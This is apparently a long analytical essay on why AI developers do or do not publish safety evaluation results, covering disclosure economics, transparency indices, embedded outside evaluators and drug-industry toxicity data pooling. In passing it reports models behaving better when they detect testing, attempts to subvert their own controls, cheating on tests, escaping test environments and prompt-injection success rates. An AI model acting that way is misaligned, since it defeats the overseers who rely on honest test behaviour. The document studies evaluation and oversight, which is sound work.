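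The model leaves out the most practical reason to test, which is to find and fix faults. A developer wants to know if its coding agent deletes customers' files, whatever buyers infer from the result. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest where a bad result would be expensive to fix and customers would not notice the improvement, as with some tests for catastrophic misuse.

### Where AI departs from the model

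Unravelling requires buyers to believe the results that developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that, of the companies it assessed, only IBM had published a risk evaluation with enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat it. None had properly disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so buyers could not tell whether a high score reflected ability or memorisation. If buyers therefore discount every published score, a developer with a good result gains less by publishing it, and developers with worse results come under less suspicion when they stay silent.

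Even an honest, repeatable result may be weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, as saying it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings tested. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do.

The model also requires that buyers can rank developers on a single scale. Developers word their capability thresholds differently and choose their own tests, so a buyer often has no comparable results. An outside tester that runs the same test on everyone can solve this for released models. Gray Swan's tracker covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of them measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material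 that the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan had developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the result in Nvidia's favor.

The same tracker shows why a single safety score would be misleading. Google's newest models did best on prompt injection, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the highest cheating rates. A developer with a mixed record can publish only the flattering result, and a buyer who sees one good score may not think to ask for more. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That is most likely on prompt injection, because attacks put the customer's own data at risk.

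Buyers care much less about catastrophic hazards, which gives developers less reason to disclose them. Suppose buyers pay only *w* for each extra point of safety, where *w* is less than one. Publishing then earns *wt* − *c* and silence earns *wt*/2, so the threshold becomes 2*c*/*w*. With the cost of publishing fixed at 10, developers above 20 publish if buyers value safety fully, and only those above 40 publish if buyers value it at half. If buyers value it at a fifth, the threshold reaches 100 and nobody publishes.

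There is some evidence that demanding customers get developers to disclose more. The three highest scorers in the transparency index (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses, whose staff can question developers before signing a contract. However, none of the three trains models at the frontier, so they also give away less by being open.

### What the transparency indices show

For the 2025 index, a team from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the team collected public information with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, and their scores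 rose by nearly ten points on average.

The average score on the 2025 index was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Much of this fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team made several harder to satisfy. The team also added new companies, two of which (xAI and Midjourney) came last with 14 points. Most of the companies scored in both years also fell, from two points at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but they were facing harder questions. A few did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also urges care in interpreting the fall. The 2025 edition was still the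 latest when that article appeared in October 2026.

The evaluation figures don't depend on that comparison. At release, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published results from risk tests run beforehand. The team suggests that publishing risk results could invite lawsuits. A company misses the risk indicator if it ran no tests, withheld the results or published them late. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened, and in Dye's model this uncertainty protects silent firms.

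Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the ranking. The team attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid a conspicuously low score but having little incentive to stand out. This would fit a market in which buyers punish the worst firms and ignore differences among the rest. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part, which may be the easiest way for a company to avoid a low score.

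But the overall ranking is a poor guide to how these companies share evaluation results. A third of the indicators concern training data, computing power and other inputs, where frontier developers have the most to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of those 34 points. On the smaller group of indicators about risks, the five members were far apart:

| Company | Risk indicators met | Mitigation indicators met |
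|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 60% | 80% |
| Amazon | 40% | 60% |
| Google | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% |

Each group has only five indicators, so one disclosure changes a company's score by 20 points. Even so, a shared incentive to be average does not explain the gap between Anthropic and Meta, which seem to have made different choices under similar pressure.

Members of the forum do much better when the questions are mostly about safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The six forum members took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%, while the average for all the companies was 53%. Some of the promises were about sharing information with other companies and with government,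 and belonging to a forum for this purpose counted towards the score, so membership itself explains part of their lead.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent comparison in July. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability tests and outside testing, the top three each got a C+, Meta got a D+, and no other company scored above a D−.

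The grades for information sharing were higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But two of the ten indicators behind these grades are whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, so a company can improve its grade without publishing any test results.

Rankings seem to draw out some information. For the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights, whereas 8 of the 13 in the 2025 index had disclosed their security measures, partly because the index team asked. But companies can refuse to answer. Fourteen submitted reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025, and the ones that refused have so far faced no obvious consequences.

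### The disclosures of summer 2026

A series of incidents with AI agents in 2026 shows how developers behave when a competitor has just admitted something embarrassing. Hugging Face, the victim, made the first disclosure when it reported an attack on its platform on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report.

| Date | Who disclosed | What came before |
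|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The attack on its own platform |
| Later in July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's report |
| 30 July | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure, and a review of Anthropic's own test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| September | Google | A press report about a test in May |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the Hugging Face breach "sparked a wave of admissions". Dye's model gives one possible explanation. Before July, a developer that said nothing might not have searched its records. Afterwards, customers and journalists could assume that every large developer had searched, so silence began to look like concealment. In the earlier example, raising the share of developers that have looked from 50% to 90% cut the value of silence from 41 to 24.

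Anthropic's case supports this best, because the company found its three incidents by reviewing its own test runs. But developers may have disclosed together because they all went looking at the same time, rather than because they had become more willing to publish what they found. Some may have expected outsiders to discover the incidents anyway. Google's case counts against peer pressure, because three competitors had come forward by early August and Google still disclosed only after the press reported on its test, though perhaps nobody at Google had regarded the test as an incident until then.

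When an agent reaches a system outside the company, as in these incidents, someone else may notice and report it, but nobody outside will notice a bad score on a virology test. The summer's disclosures are therefore fairly good evidence that developers will admit to things others could reveal, but weak evidence that they will admit to things only they know. Disclosure also had legal consequences, since California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents.

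### Embedded evaluators

If buyers doubt what a developer publishes about itself, the developer can bring in an outside evaluator. An evaluator embedded in the company with employee-like access can confirm that a test took place, check how hard the testers tried, and see results the company would rather leave out. This addresses two of the obstacles, because it makes good results believable and makes it harder for the developer to hide a result by pretending it never ran the test.

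In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to take in evaluators on these terms, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later an industry group of evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

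1. Evaluators are independent of the company. They have no other significant business with it, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and keep full editorial control.
2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
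4. The company cannot retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that would do this work, so they would benefit from generous terms. The conditions still make sense for buyers, because each removes a reason to distrust a favourable report.

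Anthropic's first arrangement falls short of the independence condition. In mid-September it announced that a team from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. A sceptical buyer can infer less from the approval of an evaluator that depends on the product's success, even if that evaluator is honest.

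OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside assessors. They are METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which study how models work and behave). METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish.

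Apollo's project is the best documented of the four. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will look at training, tests and the company's internal use of its models, and will ask whether anyone could detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning.

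UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists considerable limits on this access. Apollo can examine only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. It can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can restrict what supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

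NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody was forcing OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

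Two terms of the agreement are more valuable than they may look. OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If a developer could secretly block findings, readers of a mild report would face the problem in Dye's model. They could not tell whether the evaluators had found nothing serious or had not been allowed to report what they found. If evaluators can report that evidence is missing, readers have a reason to be suspicious, though they still have to judge whether the company withheld it to protect a trade secret or to hide a fault.

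The pilot is also clearly better than the usual arrangements. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test the model's biology capabilities, and SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. A clean result after four days is weak evidence of safety, and a buyer would have to read the details of the evaluation to know how long the testers had.

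### Whether anyone acts on what evaluators find

Reputation can discipline a developer only if the developer loses something by ignoring bad news. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most direct evidence on this. The study collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. It classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

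Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Governments were not much more responsive. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in one case.

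The 86% may include problems that developers fixed quietly, or addressed with a new safeguard they announced without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. Companies have some reason to avoid acknowledging a fault publicly, since doing so confirms that it was real. The lead researcher, Stephen Casper, also signed the evaluators' open letter, so he is not neutral on whether companies should answer to outside testers.

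The study is evidence against the idea that reputation is enough on its own. The findings were already public, so a developer would have revealed little to competitors by saying what it had done about them. If customers had been following the reports closely, a developer that had fixed the problems well would have wanted to advertise it. Most said nothing specific, which suggests that few customers were asking. The study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and argues for formal procedures that require a company to respond and someone to check the fix.

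### The charge of marketing

Critics say developers' safety publications are advertising. A long system card makes a company look responsible, and an alarming result can make its model look powerful. The transparency index gives this claim some support, since three times as many companies published capability results at release as published risk results.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem among companies that sell AI to US state and local governments. A coalition of these governments asks vendors to complete a form with 23 open questions about how a system works, what data it uses and how the vendor tested it. The paper draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or read them. Officials wanted to use the forms to check products before buying them, but vendors often treated the forms as marketing or a low-risk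 formality. Many answers lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete, not that they were accurate.

Most of these vendors were small firms, not frontier developers, and the forms covered much more than hazards. Still, the setting was close to one in which unravelling should work, because buyers could ask direct questions and compare the answers in a registry. Vendors withheld information because they worried about legal risk and competition, were unsure how people would read their answers, and saw little reward for detail. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation, but that buyers also need interviews, tests or outside evaluation.

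A disclosure made for marketing can still be informative. In Grossman and Milgrom's model, every firm publishes purely to sell its product, and buyers learn everything. The harm comes from the freedom to choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs several unrelated tests, each with a score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best. The published score averages 50 with one test, 75 with three, and 91 with ten, although the AI model is no safer. Buyers can correct for this only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

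Developers could answer the charge of selective reporting by naming their tests before they know the results and then reporting all of them in every release. Anthropic partly does this for its virology tasks by setting a level worth noting in advance, so it cannot change that level after seeing the score. Disclosures that hurt the company are also hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic disclosed that its biology filters had failed on contractors' traffic, and it let METR say publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its own conclusion. A cynic could reply that a company admits small faults so that readers will trust it about large ones. Readers can test that explanation only when someone outside the company has seen the results it did not publish.

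## Drug toxicology and the idea of hazard measurement as a common good

Few buyers will pay more for a model because its developer tests carefully for catastrophic hazards, so a developer that shares those tests needs some other reward. That reward could be its rivals' tests, shared in return. Drug companies have done something like this. They compete hard to sell medicines, but since 2006 they have worked together on tests for kidney damage and pooled thousands of animal studies. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on what kind of good a hazard test is, and on what made pooling worthwhile for the drug companies.

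### Public goods, club goods and free riding

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that its provider cannot keep anyone from using, such as a weather forecast broadcast by radio. Many people can also use a club good at once, but its provider can exclude non-members, as the owner of a subscription database does. Free riding means using what others contribute without contributing oneself. It is a constant problem with public goods because people get the same benefit whether or not they contribute, while a club can exclude those who don't.

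A hazard test is mostly a club good. Six developers can run the same virology questions as easily as one, and whoever wrote the questions can decide who receives them. Publishing the test makes it close to a public good, but the test becomes less useful once models train on the questions. Scoring software and threat-model summaries don't have this problem.

The safety a test produces is a public good in the strict sense. If a developer uses a rival's test to catch a dangerous flaw before release, the chance of a disaster falls for everyone, including developers that contributed nothing, and no club of developers can withhold that benefit or trade it. The phrase "common good" blurs the difference between this safety and the test itself, which its owner can trade.

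Suppose that four developers can each contribute one hazard test to a pool. A test costs its maker 3 and is worth 2 to every developer, including the maker. If anyone can use the pool, a developer's net gain depends on how many others contribute:

| Other developers contributing | Gain from contributing | Gain from free riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |

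A developer is better off by 1 if it withholds its test, whatever the others do. But if all four withhold their tests, each gets 0 instead of the 5 it would get if they all shared.

If only contributors can use the pool, a developer gets 5 by joining three other contributors and nothing by staying out, so it joins. Even with only two members, each gets 1. A developer that joins first still loses 1 if nobody follows, so someone has to persuade several developers to commit at the same time.

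The club doesn't have to exclude outsiders completely. If they can still get a share *s* of the tests' value, through published papers or staff who change jobs, a developer gains 6*s* by staying out, so joining is better as long as *s* is below five sixths. Outsiders also benefit if the tests make the whole industry safer. Suppose each test is worth 2, of which *x* comes from using the test and the rest from a safer industry. An outsider then gets 3 × (2 − *x*), which is less than the 5 it would gain by joining whenever *x* is above one third. A club can therefore last if its members get fairly modest private benefits, but not if they gain almost nothing except general safety.

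Contributing can also be the better choice without any exclusion if the developers expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they each contribute a new test for every generation of models, and all stop for good once anyone holds back. A developer that holds back gains 6 once and nothing afterwards, while one that contributes gains 5 every generation. If a developer values the next generation's gains at a fraction *d* of this generation's, contributing is worth 5 ÷ (1 − *d*), which is more than 6 when *d* is above one sixth.

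That condition is easy to meet, but it applies only if the others notice immediately. If they take two generations to notice, *d* has to be above 0.41, and they may never notice if a developer shares a mediocre test and keeps its best one. A developer that expects to be far ahead soon and to need nothing from the others will also place little value on their future contributions.

So far, each developer's only burden from sharing has been the work of making the test. Suppose the leading developer also loses *L* in business because rivals learn something from its test that they can sell. It then gains 5 − *L* from being in the club, so it leaves if *L* is more than 5. The remaining three gain 3 each. If the strongest of those loses more than 3 by sharing, it leaves too. The last two gain only 1 each, so even a small competitive loss would wipe out that gain and end the club.

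It can sometimes prevent this by letting the leader hold something back. Suppose *L* is 7 for the complete test but only 3 for a reduced version, which is worth 1.5 to each of the others instead of 2. The leader gains 2 by sharing the reduced version, so it stays. The other three gain 4.5 each, more than the 3 they would get without the leader.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts the whole cost of the test as a cost of sharing. Developers already build hazard tests for their own use. If a developer would spend the 3 anyway, sharing adds only the labour of documenting the test for others, perhaps 0.5, plus any competitive loss. The developer still gains nothing by giving the test away, but a much smaller return is enough to make sharing worthwhile.

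### When one developer's accident hurts the others

A developer may also benefit from a rival's safety when the rival gives nothing back, because a catastrophe with one company's model could bring restrictions and public distrust on all of them. The benefit of sharing a safeguard test is then the loss a rival's catastrophe would cause the developer, multiplied by how much sharing reduces the probability of that catastrophe. To use invented figures, if the loss would be $20 billion and sharing the test lowered the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, sharing would be worth $20 million. That could easily exceed what the developer loses by sharing scoring software or a threat-model summary.

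The argument works only for accidents that people blame on AI in general. When they blame one company, its rivals may gain its customers. A buyer whose AI agent deletes files can try another supplier's agent and see whether it does better. Rare, dangerous failures are harder to compare, because a supplier cannot easily prove that its model would never do what a rival's model did once. Such failures may put buyers off the whole industry. But independent testing is making the companies easier to tell apart. A company that does well on Gray Swan's cheating test has less to fear from a competitor's scandal and may profit from it.

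Shared damage doesn't remove free riding either, since each developer would still prefer that the others do the work of preventing accidents. Each developer also counts only its own losses, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so an accident that kills a million people counts for no more than one that only bankrupts the company. A developer worried about a careless rival can also protect itself in other ways, such as lobbying for rules that bind the rival. Even so, the argument is most persuasive for catastrophic hazards, which buyers reward developers least for addressing.

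*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine a related problem between an AI company and its customers. In it, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much safety training to give the language model, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

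The provider's training benefits every firm at once, but the provider captures only part of that benefit in its fees, so it may invest too little. In Tsoy's model, if the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how well its training data carries over to the firms' tasks. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't make the extra payment.

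When the provider does more safety training, the firms do less, and the total stays the same until the provider has done everything the firms would have done. If shared hazard tests had the same effect, developers that received them would cut back their own testing, and sharing would save money without making anyone's model safer.

Tsoy's model supports the general point that companies underinvest in safety when much of the benefit goes to others. But it leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, so it cannot show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would offset that underinvestment. The main version also has only one provider, so it cannot show whether rival providers would share with each other.

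### How drug companies agreed on tests for kidney damage

Every drug company loses money on compounds that turn out to be toxic. According to a press release from Nature Biotechnology, organ damage eliminates a third or more of all compounds that enter development. Kidney damage is especially hard to catch early. The standard blood tests measure creatinine and urea nitrogen, two waste products that build up when the kidneys stop clearing them. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), a report by US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewers, explains that these tests are not sensitive or specific enough for early detection. Companies had developed better markers in-house but had not shared them. A private marker helps a company choose between its own compounds, but regulators have little reason to trust it.

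The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC) began working on this problem in 2006 under the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that organises joint research by the FDA and industry. Its members agreed to check each other's markers and submit the results to regulators together. This was pre-competitive work, which rivals do jointly because none expects to win customers by owning it.

Researchers at Merck and Novartis identified and tested the new kidney markers, then passed their findings to the other members of the consortium for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium considered 22 markers, found that many lacked enough data, and submitted seven, all proteins that laboratories can measure in urine.

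In these experiments, researchers gave rats either a compound known to damage the kidneys or a harmless one for comparison, for up to three weeks. They measured proteins in the rats' urine and the standard markers in their blood. Pathologists then examined kidney tissue under a microscope, which is the accepted way to establish damage.

The researchers compared the markers using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen animal with kidney damage has a more abnormal reading than a randomly chosen animal without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect marker would score 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) reports that in Novartis's studies, a protein called Kim-1 scored 0.89 for damage to the kidney's tubules, against 0.72 for creatinine and 0.75 for urea nitrogen. For damage to the filtering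 units, cystatin C scored 0.90, while creatinine scored 0.55, barely better than guessing.

In 2008, both regulators accepted all seven markers for a narrow purpose. The FDA's *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity* (2008), a letter to the consortium dated 14 April, allows companies to use them voluntarily in rat studies, in addition to the standard tests, but does not accept them for routine monitoring of patients. The European agency reached much the same conclusion. Companies could now present results from the markers as evidence that regulators had agreed to consider, but DOTmed reported that any company that chose to collect the new measurements had to submit them.

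The consortium's members checked each other's results less than its purpose suggests. Of the 43 rat studies in the submission, Novartis supplied 19, Merck 20 and the FDA 4. According to the European Medicines Agency's summary, Kim-1 was the only one of the seven markers that both companies had measured. Blank and colleagues note that only two kidney toxins, and none of the harmless compounds, were tested at all three sites. They also question whether the pathologists examined the tissue without knowing which animals had received a toxin.

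Merck and Novartis contributed nearly all the data, and the other members could use the result. The two companies presumably found this worthwhile because they had already paid for the markers and wanted regulators to accept them. A consortium may not need equal contributions if a few members benefit enough to justify doing most of the work.

Progress was slow after the 2008 decision on rats. The FDA's *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* dates the application for use in people to July 2015. The agency accepted a panel of six markers in 2018, but only for detecting kidney damage in healthy volunteers in early trials, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*. The Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* calls this the FDA's first qualification of any safety marker for clinical use and lists a later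 success with a liver marker.

Many similar efforts never got that far. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 procedures on such markers at the European regulator between 2008 and 2020, nine of which ended in a formal opinion accepting the marker. Pooled evidence also depends on the reliability of the members that supply it. *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol* recounts that the regulator withdrew a letter of support for a marker of liver injury after misconduct at one of the collaborating centres.

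### eTOX and the honest broker

The kidney project mainly shared a method. A European project called eTOX asked companies for the results of their past animal studies, which they guard more closely than methods and rarely publish. Briggs, Barber and colleagues (2014) explain in *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* that a company whose compound has failed may still be working on related compounds and not want competitors to see the chemistry. Journals also have little interest in routine toxicology.

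eTOX ran from January 2010 to December 2016 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Thirteen drug companies took part, along with universities and small technology firms, and total funding came to €18.7 million. The aim was a database in which a chemist could look up compounds similar to a new drug candidate and see which organs they had harmed. The companies could not easily do this even with their own records, most of which were on paper or in scanned files. Briggs, Cases and colleagues (2012), in *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, report that none of the 13 could say from its own data which kind of liver damage was most common in its rat studies.

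An honest broker, a neutral body that holds rivals' confidential data and releases only what the rules allow, made the sharing possible. The project chose Lhasa Limited, a British charity that had already handled confidential data for drug companies. Each company sorted its data into four classes, which Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe:

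| Class | What others could see |
|---|---|
| Public | Everything, on request, including people outside the project |
| Non-confidential | Chemical structure and toxicity results, for project members |
| Confidential | Toxicity results only, for project members; the broker held the structure |
| Private | Nothing; the owner used the data to check the project's predictions |

The confidential class did the most to let companies share data while keeping their secrets. A rival could learn that some compound had damaged rats' livers at a given dose, but not what the compound was. Researchers who needed the structure to build a predictive model had to sign a secrecy agreement with its owner. All the partners promised not to try to work out the hidden structures. The companies would eventually run the software behind their own firewalls, so nobody else could see which compounds they were looking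 up. When outsiders asked for data, the company that owned it had the final say.

Collection started very slowly. Two years into the project, the companies had identified 2,091 reports for sharing, but contractors had finished extracting data from only 106 of them, and 15 were in the database. Most companies needed permission from research heads and patent departments for each structure or report. The later figures come from Cases and colleagues and from Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*, the project's final account:

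| Date | Study records | Compounds | Compounds with hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2012 | 1,073 | 160 | 34% |
| August 2014 | 4,291 | 1,403 | 37% |
| December 2016 | 8,196 | 1,947 | 25% |

The final number of compounds was close to the companies' early estimate of about 1,900, though the two figures don't cover quite the same archives because some companies joined later. The database was less complete for studies than for compounds, since the early estimate had counted roughly 10,736 eligible reports from short studies alone.

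Companies disagreed about which data were too sensitive to share. Briggs and colleagues wrote in 2012 that some worried most about drugs already on the market and others about drugs in development. Even abandoned compounds could become valuable again if someone "re-discovered" them for another disease. Sanz and colleagues credit the eventual progress to several things besides the broker, including legal agreements, trust that grew as the companies worked together, outside pressure to share, and a snowball effect as more companies contributed.

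Besides secrecy, the project had to deal with companies using different words for the same findings, which meant mapping 105,000 terms to 7,300 standard ones. In 2014 the software's predictive models still relied on public data, because the pooled studies used different doses, species and durations and were hard to compare. By the end there were nearly 200 models, but only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals, a main aim of the project.

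Looking up similar compounds proved more useful. One company found that for more than 15% of the compounds in the database, other companies had worked on the same biological target. Its scientists could then check whether a side effect came from the target or from a particular molecule. In some cases a company could compare its compound with a competitor's without testing more animals.

eTOX was therefore a club good, and largely remained one. The public could see only a small part of the database, and when the grant ended, the small technology firms took over selling access to it. *Unlocking the potential of in silico chemical safety assessment* confirms that eTOX and its successor shared data "on a with-cost basis". Someone has to pay for maintenance, and charging for access is one way to do it, but a researcher outside the club gets little benefit.

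The companies later shared more. The successor project, eTRANSAFE, ran from 2017 to 2023 and collected almost 10,000 studies with results for individual animals, where eTOX had shared only group results. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues argue in *eTRANSAFE* that drug companies cooperate more easily on safety because it is not the main area in which they compete. These researchers worked on the project, so they have some interest in presenting it as a success, but companies are unlikely to have contributed more detailed data if the earlier sharing had hurt them.

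### Whether AI developers meet the same conditions

Four conditions seem to have made pooling pay for the drug companies:

1. Data on abandoned compounds had little commercial value, and the companies could hide the most valuable part.
2. Regulators rewarded an accepted method.
3. Toxicity was costly to every company.
4. A neutral party held the data.

Neither project depended on all four equally. eTOX had no regulator waiting to approve its database, and the kidney consortium needed much less secrecy. Public money also paid for work that the companies might not have funded themselves.

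The most serious difference is the commercial value of the data. A company has little left to sell once a drug has failed, whereas an AI hazard score often describes a product the developer is currently selling. The elicitation method behind the score can also help rivals improve their own products.

Drug companies faced a version of this problem too, because a drug's benefits and its toxicity come from the same molecule. They dealt with it by sharing toxicity data while keeping the molecule's structure secret. An AI developer could similarly describe a failure, or how it built a test, without revealing its training and elicitation methods. Hiding the source would be harder for AI developers. The eTOX database had nearly 2,000 compounds from 13 companies, but only a handful of developers work at the frontier, so rivals could often guess which model an anonymous score belonged to.

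Some useful data reveals nothing about the product. In eTRANSAFE, researchers reused results from control animals, which had not received the drug under test, to build "virtual control groups" that might one day replace some live animals. The closest equivalent in AI is the human baseline, such as experts' scores on a virology test. Finding and paying the experts is expensive, but their scores reveal nothing about any developer's model, so developers could pool them with almost no competitive loss.

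Another problem is that AI evaluation results go out of date faster than toxicology data. A rat's liver reacts to a chemical much as it did thirty years ago, so old toxicology studies keep their scientific value after the compound has lost its commercial value. AI developers replace their models within months. The kidney markers took ten months from first submission to acceptance, and eTOX had 15 reports in its database after two years. An AI consortium working at that pace would mostly hold results for models no longer in use.

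The best reply is that evaluation methods stay useful after the models they were used on are replaced. A good threat model, or a description of how agents escape from a test environment, can apply to the next several generations. Rapid turnover also gives developers less to lose from sharing, because a retired model is commercially similar to an abandoned drug. AI developers would avoid the slowest part of eTOX's work, since their test records are already electronic. They would still have to agree on definitions, including those of capability thresholds, just as the drug companies had to standardise their terms.

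No regulator approves frontier models on the basis of a shared test, so AI developers lack the reward that Merck and Novartis were seeking. This matters most for methods, because a company can use its own test internally without anyone's agreement, and the main reason to put it through a joint review is to have an outside authority accept the results. However, the reward in the kidney project was modest, since the markers were optional and companies still had to run the standard tests. The eTOX companies pooled their data without any promise of approval, because it helped their own chemists spot bad compounds sooner. AI developers could find a similar practical use for data on each other's failures. Governments could also create a stronger incentive, as European chemicals law does by making companies share data from animal tests in return for payment.

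Drug companies and AI developers also differ in how much a hazard costs the company that finds it. Briggs and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 35% of drug projects fail because of toxicity found in animal studies. Each failure wastes money already spent, so better prediction pays for itself even if nobody outside the company cares about safety. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability can often add safeguards and release the model anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1. A catastrophe would be very expensive for every developer, but a company may find it hard to justify spending on something that has not happened yet.

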